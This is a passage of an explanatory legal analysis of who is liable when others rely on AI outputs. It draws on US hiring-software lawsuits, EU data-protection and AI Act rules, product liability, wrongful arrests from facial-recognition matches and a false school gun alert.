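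In December 2025 Kistler applied for two jobs at PayPal through web addresses that contained Eightfold's name, and she got no interview. She says she received no separate notice that anyone would compile a report on her, no copy of it and no chance to correct it. Her lawyers allege, only "upon information and belief", that Eightfold gathered her social media profiles and location data. The Act gives people the right to see their files so that they don't have to guess what is in them. Kistler doesn't have to prove that the score was biased or wrong, only that Eightfold was an agency under the Act and did not follow the required procedures.

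Eightfold denies that it is an agency. It told the court that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July brief, it also said that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) similarly argues that courts should ask who operates the reporting function, not who built the tool.

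A 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California supports this defence. The mortgage company Fannie Mae licensed software that lenders used to check whether it would buy their loans, and the software had wrongly treated a couple's earlier sale of their home as a foreclosure. Two of the three judges held that the lenders, not Fannie Mae, assembled and evaluated information when they used the software. However, those lenders had obtained the credit reports themselves, whereas the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, keeps applicants' data, and can use it when they apply elsewhere. If they prove this, Eightfold will look much more like an agency.

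It is harder to decide whether training a model counts as assembling information. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, wrote that a company could be "assembling" information if it collects people's data to train a model that scores workers. The complaint relies on this guidance, but the Bureau withdrew it in May 2025. Training data also mostly concern other people. A company that trained on a million old applications, but scored Kistler only on the CV she sent to PayPal, would not obviously have assembled a file on her. The claim is stronger if the company also looked up information about her. Eightfold says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to the National Law Review. Even if that is right, the customer that provided data about an applicant might not be the employer now considering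 her.

Eightfold moved the case to the federal court in San Francisco and asked it in April to dismiss the claims. At the start of October, Mills (2026) still treated the main question as undecided in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

### Workday and the employer's agent

Another lawsuit treats the software vendor as part of the employer. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers who used its software to screen applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and never got past the screening. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

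US discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software performed that function. By contrast, she reasoned, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 is not an agent, because the employer chose the rule and the program only carried it out.

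Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that did not know about this would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be.

She dismissed several other claims. Workday was not an employment agency, because it screened people who had already applied and did not find candidates. Mobley had not shown that Workday meant to discriminate, and awareness of a harmful effect was not enough. His claim that Workday aided employers' discrimination failed because he had not identified an employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew of it. That claim resembles complicity under Article 16, since both require someone else's wrong and the helper's knowledge of it. The agency theory requires neither and treats the screening as Workday's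 own act, so Mobley can win by showing that the software disproportionately excluded a protected group without adequate justification.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join Mobley's age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to jobs elsewhere because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its Californian headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. Law360's running page on the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023), records that in July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an immediate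 appeal on whether applicants can bring age claims like Mobley's. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools consider only qualifications.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed nationwide classes and break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions, that each customer chooses whether to switch the features on, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

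The comparison between the two groups of employers is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but rejection is so common that similar complaints from both groups do not show that the software had no effect. A better test would compare the scores and outcomes of older and younger applicants. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Applicants also have no easy way to find out whether software scored them. If the Eightfold plaintiffs win, vendors like Eightfold might have to make sure that applicants are told.

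Mobley's theory gives vendors a mixed incentive. A vendor looks less like an agent when recruiters freely depart from its ranking, so Workday benefits if its customers actually review applications themselves. But Workday's website advertised that it could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates, and Judge Lin cited this against the company. The theory would not help the traveller, because it depends on how employment statutes define an employer.

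### When "for information only" protects the maker

Heller's disclaimer worked because the agency read it before relying on the reference. The agency could hardly say that Heller had accepted a responsibility it had expressly refused. A similar disclaimer on a flag would probably protect Company A against a claim by Agency B, which has lawyers and can negotiate. It would not protect a company that knew its report was false, since a disclaimer does not excuse fraud.

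English courts can also refuse to enforce an unreasonable disclaimer under a 1977 statute. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that the chimneys were unsupported. The buyer, Mrs Smith, had paid for the valuation and received a copy, which disclaimed responsibility and advised her to get her own survey. She did not get one, and a chimney collapsed. Surveyors knew that about nine in ten such buyers relied on the lender's valuation. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because many buyers could not easily afford a second survey. It suggested the result might differ for commercial property or very expensive houses.

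*Smith* is a useful precedent where a maker knows that people ignore its warnings. But Service C, unlike Mrs Smith, is a government service that could interview the traveller at little cost, so a judge would probably have less sympathy if it ignored the caveat and then sued Company A.

Under the FCRA, a disclaimer matters mainly as evidence of what the maker intended and expected. Three disputes show how much depends on the maker's conduct:

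- Thomson Reuters sold a search service and made customers promise not to use it for hiring. A state health department did so anyway and rejected an applicant because of a theft conviction that he did not have. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Thomson Reuters, because it had not intended to supply consumer reports and had taken real steps to prevent such use.
- Spokeo, a people-search website, had marketed its profiles to recruiters. It then changed its terms to forbid this use, but according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it did not make sure that its existing customers stopped. In 2012 it paid $800,000 to settle the FTC's case.
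- TransUnion told car dealers in its contract not to refuse anyone solely because of a terrorism alert. Sandra Cortez spent hours at a dealership after an alert confused her with a Colombian woman 27 years younger. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the alert was part of a consumer report whatever the contract said, because it bore directly on whether the dealer could lawfully give her credit.

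Together, these cases suggest that banning a use protects a maker that tries to enforce the ban, but gives little protection if the maker advertises that use or designs the product for it. They don't establish exactly what a maker must do when it learns that one customer has broken the rules. Cutting that customer off would be the safest response. The Spokeo settlement is weaker authority than the two rulings because no judge tested the FTC's case.

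A disclaimer might help defeat a claim by the affected person, who never agreed to it. Section 311 requires the recipient's reliance to have been reasonable. If Service C's officers ignored a clear caveat, Company A could argue that their reliance was unreasonable and that the traveller's claim must therefore fail, even though the caveat had not protected him.

Company A's knowledge would weaken that argument. Suppose Company A receives monthly reports showing that Service C detains people on the basis of its flags alone, and it keeps supplying the flags. Some police forces have similarly made arrests on face matches despite written warnings. The traveller could argue that Company A was careless in continuing to supply the flags, not in making one inaccurate statement. American tort law generally does not excuse a defendant because of a third party's misconduct if the risk of that misconduct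 is what made the defendant's conduct careless. English courts are slower to hold anyone liable for what a third party freely chose to do. In either country the traveller would have to prove what Company A knew, and the monthly reports in its files would be evidence of that.

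## What does European law require when an output is used by someone else?

European Union law can give Company A duties over the flag even if it was careful and has no contract with the traveller. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data, the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the revised Product Liability Directive covers injuries caused by defective products. In early December 2026, only the GDPR applies in full.

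### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA groups people who share certain characteristics and uses the group's behaviour to calculate how likely a person is to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

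Article 22 of the GDPR in principle forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. SCHUFA's answer to OQ implied that Article 22 did not apply to it, because only the lender had made a decision.

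The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could perhaps ask the lender for one, but lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. American law avoids this problem by giving the credit bureau and the lender separate duties.

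The test is weak because it depends on what someone else does with the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and advice when another does, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. The court also did not define "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 70 per cent of cases would be. A bank could also have a clerk confirm each refusal. This shouldn't make a difference if the clerk nearly always agrees with the score, but a rejected borrower would need the bank's own records to prove that the clerk does.

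### The explanation owed to the person scored

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the information she received suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate, but Dun & Bradstreet added nothing to it. An expert appointed by a second court then proposed that the company disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a year's worth of comparable scores to check hers against.

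In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand it, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would do. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Company A might tell the traveller that his score would have been 40 instead of 82 if he had used another freight agent. Dun & Bradstreet also had to account for any difference between the result it showed CK and the one the operator relied on.

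A company that considers part of an explanation to be a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override a request for access. This helps affected people considerably, but an explanation of how a company reached a score does not show that the underlying data were true. To check that, CK needed her separate right to see the data and correct them.

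### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six: providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. A provider is essentially the developer of a system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one under its own authority. Someone who only receives an output has none of these roles.

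The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, policing, and assessment by authorities of the risk posed by someone entering an EU country. Company A's screening would probably be high-risk if an EU border authority used it.

Under Article 13, the developer of a high-risk system must enable deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. Company A would have to explain whether an output of 82 is a probability or a rank, and disclose that it tested the model on only one country's port records.

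Under Article 26, a deployer must follow those instructions and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers that use such a system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must generally inform those people, though separate rules apply to law enforcement.

Much therefore depends on who runs the system. If Agency B's staff enter the traveller's details into Company A's tool, Agency B is a deployer, and Articles 13 and 26 both help the traveller. If Company A runs the screening and emails the result, Company A is arguably both developer and deployer. Agency B then has no right to instructions under Article 13 and no duty to follow them under Article 26. Service C has not used the system in either case. Anthropic's usage policy has much the same limit.

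Under Article 25, an organisation takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*). For example, if Agency B bought software for predicting late cargo and used it to rate travellers, the Act would treat Agency B as the developer. Forwarding a flag is none of these, so it doesn't change anyone's duties.

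The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, requires the original developer to give the new one technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine a developer that does not comply. However, a developer is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many software companies will presumably put that restriction in their standard terms, and an agency that ignores it will have to find the system's faults without the developer's help.

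#### Systems outside the Union

Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act also applies to developers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses their system's output within it. Without this rule, a European company could have a foreign contractor process Europeans' data on an unregulated system and send back the results.

Suppose that Company A and Agency B are outside the Union and Service C is German. Read literally, Article 2(1)(c) applies to Company A because the flag is an output used in the Union, even though Company A has never heard of Service C. But the accompanying recital refers to outputs *intended* for use in the Union, which would exclude a company with no such intention. The literal reading gives the traveller more protection, but it imposes duties on companies that could not have known about them. Agency B may be exempt in any case, because the Act does not cover foreign public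 authorities that cooperate with EU countries on law enforcement under an agreement with adequate safeguards.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 13, 25 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance.

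Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use them, their developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The 2030 date appears in an article of the law about older systems, so a tool that Company A first sells to Agency B in 2028 would probably have to comply immediately, although Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* presents 2030 as the deadline for public-authority systems in general.

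The rules already in force cover prohibited practices, staff training in AI, general-purpose models, and the labelling of chatbots and deepfakes. One prohibition could help the traveller. Since February 2025 nobody may sell or use an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them or their personality traits. If Company A's model worked only from travellers' ages, nationalities and habits, it might be illegal today. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, or tools that customs officers use to predict where smugglers have hidden goods, for instance from known trafficking routes. A flag based on a suspicious shipment would therefore be easier to defend than one based on the traveller's personal characteristics.

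Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation from a deployer that made a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article yet.

### When an output crosses the national security line

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Omnibus left this exclusion unchanged.

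Suppose an EU intelligence service runs an excluded system and sends one of its flags to the border police. According to a recital, anyone who uses such a system for law enforcement, even temporarily, must make it comply with the Act. But the police have only received a flag, not used the system, and the intelligence service can say that it produced the flag to protect national security. The better reading seems to be that a service which regularly produces flags for the police no longer uses its system *exclusively* for national security. Otherwise, the police could avoid the Act by asking another agency to run the system for them. A single tip is a harder case, which the text does not settle.

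If a system is outside the Union, the Act excludes it only if its output is used in the Union exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A foreign company's flag is therefore outside the Act while it stays with an intelligence service, but may come within it once the police act on it. The company's duties could change because one agency passed the flag to another without the company's knowledge.

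Outputs can also pass from civilian to military use. If Company A sells its system for border checks and an army obtains some of the flags, Company A keeps its duties under the Act because the system also has a civilian purpose, but the army has no duties under it.

Data protection law treats the two sides of a handover differently. In a 2020 case brought by Privacy International, the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a state makes telecoms companies pass data to its security agencies. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights largely govern what the agencies do afterwards with their own methods.

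### Defective software and wrong information

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive expressly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

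The Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. Financial loss counts only if it follows from one of these harms. A man who develops post-traumatic stress disorder in a cell could claim for his treatment and the wages he lost through illness. If he came out healthy after three months, he could not claim for the time he was held or for the job he lost during it.

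#### Can a wrong assessment be a defect?

A false statement is not normally a defective product. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. Mantrov analyses the ruling in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*. The case arose under the old rules, but a recital in the new Directive also excludes information from the definition of a product.

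By that reasoning, the flag is information, so the traveller cannot sue over it as a defective product, but he may be able to sue over the software that produced it. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) tentatively proposes asking who primarily uses the software. Under that test, Company A has supplied a product if Agency B operates its tool. If Company A operates the tool itself and sends only the results, it has supplied a service, which the Directive does not cover.

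The claim may still succeed. In an older case, a hospital treating a patient used a defective liquid made by another hospital run by the same municipality. The Court of Justice allowed product liability even though the patient had received a medical service. The Institute suggests that a company could similarly be liable as the manufacturer of software it built for its own service, but warns that judges may refuse to separate the software from the service when they are closely interwoven. Company A's software and service are hardly distinguishable, since the service consists of running the model.

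Even then, a false flag does not prove that the software was defective. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A program that confuses two travellers with the same surname would probably be defective. A model that gives high scores to everyone from one town because of an error in its training data might also be defective. But any model that predicts human behaviour will sometimes be wrong, so a model with a low and well-documented error rate may produce a false flag without being defective.

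The traveller would get some help with proof. If his claim is plausible, the court can order Company A to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if he shows that one is likely but proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons. Company A can rebut either presumption. Once the high-risk rules apply, a breach of Article 13 of the AI Act might help him too, because under the Directive the court must presume a defect if a product doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage he suffered.

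Company A's contract could not exclude its liability to him. The company's caveats would still matter, because judges consider a product's instructions when they decide whether it is defective. But judges must also consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, so a caveat such as "this flag is only a lead" would carry less weight if Company A could foresee that officers would treat the flag as grounds for arrest.

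The traveller must prove that the software caused his injury. The European Law Institute says this may be difficult when an output only prompted a person to make a harmful decision. National law decides whether that counts as causation. If he proves causation, Service C's contribution to the harm does not by itself reduce Company A's liability. Company A may have to pay in full and then try to recover some of the money from others.

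### What each of them owes the traveller

Suppose Company A and Agency B are in the EU and Service C is not. Company A decides for itself how and why to score travellers, which makes it a *controller* under the GDPR. If it processed data only on Agency B's instructions, a traveller would have most of his data protection rights against Agency B.

| | Data protection law | AI Act in December 2026 | Product liability from 9 December 2026 |
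|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Access, correction, compensation for a breach, and perhaps an explanation of the 82 | Little, unless the profiling ban applies | Compensation for covered injuries, if new software was defective |
| Agency B | Checks before it shares the flag, and a warning to Service C if the flag proves wrong | Little, unless the profiling ban applies | Normally nothing, since it did not make the software |
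| Service C | Normally nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

It is uncertain whether Company A owes an explanation. Under the SCHUFA judgment, it does if the recipient draws strongly on the score. Agency B's staff review each flag, and if they regularly reject some, the score does not determine what Agency B does. Service C relies on the score completely, but Company A never sent it the flag, and the Court of Justice has not considered a score that passes through two recipients. If only the first recipient counts, Agency B's review could reopen the gap that the judgment was meant to close, because Company A would have made no automated decision, Agency B would have made a human one, and Service C, which followed the score, would be beyond the Union's reach.

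The traveller has other data protection rights that do not depend on this point. If he proves that the flag rests on false data, Company A must correct the data and inform everyone who received them from it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. He can ask who those recipients were. He can also seek compensation for distress caused by a breach of the GDPR. The Product Liability Directive would cover that distress only if it amounted to a medical condition. National law can restrict some of these rights for reasons such as public security.

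Agency B would probably come under a separate law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, because it was looking for smugglers. That directive requires police and similar authorities to check the quality of personal data before sending it, as far as practicable. Where possible, they must include the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate, reliable and current the data are. In effect, Agency B has a statutory duty to attach caveats, whether or not Company A wrote any. If Agency B learns that it sent something false, it must tell the recipient without delay. It also needs a legal basis for sending the flag outside the Union, which may require it to assess Service C's safeguards. A recital adds that it should take into account whether the data will be used for cruel or inhuman treatment.

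The traveller's position would be better if Service C were in the Union. The Law Enforcement Directive forbids fully automated decisions that seriously harm a person, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Service C could reply that an officer made the arrest, but the traveller could use Service C's own rules to prove that the officer had to detain everyone the software flagged and so made no decision.

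## Do recipients obey the warnings that come with an AI output?

Suppose Company A screens 100,000 travellers, of whom 100 are smugglers. Its model catches 90 per cent of the smugglers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore produces 90 true flags and 999 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of flagged travellers are smugglers. Company A could truthfully advertise that its model classifies 99 per cent of travellers correctly.

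An officer who knew all this would look at the shipping records before arresting anyone, but he receives only the flag. To work out the 8 per cent, he needs to know how many smugglers the model catches, how often it flags innocent people, and how common smugglers are among the people screened. Company A can measure the first two on its test data, but the third depends on whom Agency B chose to screen. If Agency B had run the same model on 1,000 people already under suspicion, 100 of them smugglers, it would have received 90 true flags and 9 false ones. About 91 per cent of the flags would then have been correct, but each would have looked the same to Service C as a flag from the original screening.

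The officer can't tell from the caveat "this is only a lead" which of these situations he is in, but obeying it would protect most of the innocent travellers. Suppose he makes a second, unrelated check that also catches 90 per cent of smugglers and wrongly implicates 1 per cent of innocent people. Of the 1,089 people flagged in the first example, about 81 smugglers and 10 innocent people would also fail the second check, so 89 per cent of those who failed both would be smugglers. The second check has to be independent, because if he only reviews the evidence the model used, he may repeat its mistakes.

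### Face matches that are only leads

Police use of facial recognition is the best-documented test of whether recipients obey this caveat. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database. If that person is not in the database, all of those faces belong to other people. Many police departments therefore tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other evidence before making an arrest.

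The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated whether police obey the warnings that come with facial recognition matches. It identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 were too thin to show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

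These figures count departments, not arrests, so they don't mean that officers ignored the caveat in two-thirds of cases. The 23 departments were the ones that kept detailed records and released them, so others may do better or worse. Nobody knows how often the matches are wrong. The software is almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but no independent test has used the blurred images and long candidate lists that police work with.

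The newspaper counted at least eight wrongful arrests. In one case, police near St Louis accused Christopher Gatlin of beating a security guard on a railway platform. The image they ran through facial recognition showed a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The city's policy warned that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. Detectives showed Gatlin's photograph to the guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. The guard first pointed to another man, and chose Gatlin only after a detective prompted him to imagine the men in a hat. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The lead detective later told Gatlin's lawyer that he did not think this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

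The witness who picked Gatlin out may have repeated the software's mistake, though the detectives could say that the choice corroborated the match. The software selects people because they look like the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them among five strangers may well choose that person even if he is innocent. Police showed witnesses a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests known by July 2026, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the civil liberties group filed for another wrongly arrested man.

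A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. Miami police used facial recognition to correctly identify Jason Vernau in a bank's surveillance video, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent the police the wrong clip. The software could identify him but could not determine whether he had committed fraud, and he spent three days in custody.

### Detroit's rules

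In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. A Michigan state examiner had picked his driving-licence photograph from hundreds of candidates. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time. The city later paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to change its practices (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

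The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). It keeps the usual caveat, with "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION" in capitals, but adds rules that make it harder to ignore:

- Police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and the gravest burglaries, so they could not use the technology in a shoplifting case like Williams's.
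- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve every lead.
- Officers may not seek a warrant on a match and a line-up alone. They also need independent evidence before they hold a line-up, and two commanders must approve any arrest or warrant request.
- The report on the match must go to the judge with the warrant request. It must describe any defects in the probe image and explain that a result will always be false if the suspect is not in the database.

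Detroit's police are also a provider, because they run searches for other forces. Each force must first sign a formal agreement and, with every request, accept that a match is only a lead. If Detroit's police find that a force has broken the rules, they must suspend its requests until it complies. But they have to discover the violation first, and the directive doesn't require the other force to report what it did with a match.

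The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not weaken the new protections before then. Police must also report weekly to a civilian board how many searches they ran and how many produced leads. The directive does not require them to count wrong leads, though that count would best show whether the rules work.

### The cases of 2026

The ACLU's complaint concerns Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. The local police circulated pictures of the suspect, apparently photographs of a screen playing the surveillance video. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a search and emailed back the result, which the investigating officer recorded as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

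According to the complaint, the sergeant did not write that the match was only a lead, how many other people the software had returned, or how poor the image was. The investigating officer copied the 93 per cent into his warrant application. He left out that the suspect was said to be a regular customer, that Dillon had denied ever visiting the city, and that licence-plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon was arrested in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

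If they are true, the provider failed to attach a caveat, but the recipient hardly needed one. The Jacksonville Beach police had their own written order that results were "strictly investigative leads". The order did not specify what further evidence an officer needed or require him to tell a judge about the technology's limits. The 93 per cent was also as easy to misread as Company A's 82, because it measured how similar two pictures were, not the probability that they showed the same man. A look-alike could also score 93, and a search of a database as large as Florida's, which held more than 38 million images in 2022, is likely to find one.

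A federal judge in Kentucky has ruled on a similar claim by Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was jailed on suspicion of cheque fraud after a detective in Florence allegedly relied on a face match alone. Florence was one of the 15 departments in the Washington Post's investigation, and the local prosecutor defended its officers at the time, saying they had to be allowed to use common sense. On 6 November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith held that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects American officials from being sued.

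The detective denies wrongdoing, and the decision only lets the case continue. But the ruling gives officers a personal reason to respect the caveat, which a policy manual does not. Judge Meredith also saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. Detroit addresses the same problem by requiring officers to include the match report with a warrant request.

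Other people are still bringing claims. Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, spent months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for her. She is seeking $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The sheriff's office in Dillon's case also had a North Carolina man, Jalil Richardson, brought to Florida and held for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. The number of known cases will probably keep rising even if police improve, because old cases surface slowly. One of the 15 dates from June 2021 but became public only in April 2026.

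### A cancelled gun alert

On 20 October 2025, armed police detained students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because software had mistaken a bag of Doritos for a gun. The software, made by Omnilert, monitored about 7,000 school cameras. Two groups of people had reviewed the alert before the police arrived, and the second had cancelled it.

The sequence below combines the company's account with the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

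| Time | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's reviewers | The image, which they thought showed a gun | Forwarded it to the school system |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison | That the alert was false | Cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | The alert, but not the cancellation | Told the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | What the principal had reported | Called the local precinct, because it was after hours |
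| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Arrived at the school |

Someone who worked with the police department therefore knew the alert was false 17 minutes before the first patrol car arrived, but the officers who came did not know. They pointed guns at 16-year-old Taki Allen, handcuffed him and searched him.

Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that its staff forwarded the image because it closely resembled a gun, which the company blamed on the lighting, the colours on the bag and how Allen was holding it. A spokesman said most people would still take it for a gun. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has not released the image, citing privacy, so outsiders cannot judge the resemblance. The company also said the matter was resolved "within moments", but that describes only the alert and leaves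 out what happened to Allen.

The school system first said that the principal had followed protocol. It later said that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central safety office, which decides whether to call the police, and that principals receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness". It described the problem as a failure to follow this procedure and promised annual reminders. Its description of the procedure does not mention Omnilert's own reviewers, who had already confirmed the gun, according to the company.

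It is hard to blame the principal much. She had an alert about a gun, and waiting for confirmation would have been disastrous if the gun had been real. The problem was that the cancellation had not effectively reached her. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends the same company's alerts only to its security team, whose director says that "principals are not security experts". He reports no false positives, though his county is much smaller. This arrangement prevents a principal from acting on a cancelled alert, but if the security team misses a real one, nobody else has received it.

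Four students sued on 17 November 2026. They accuse Omnilert of negligence and want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. The complaint alleges that the software gave the bag a confidence score of 90 per cent, as Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reported. It also alleges that an officer explained the search by saying "it's the Omnilert". The state's Inspector General for Education had earlier rejected the claim that the software singled Allen out because he is black, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

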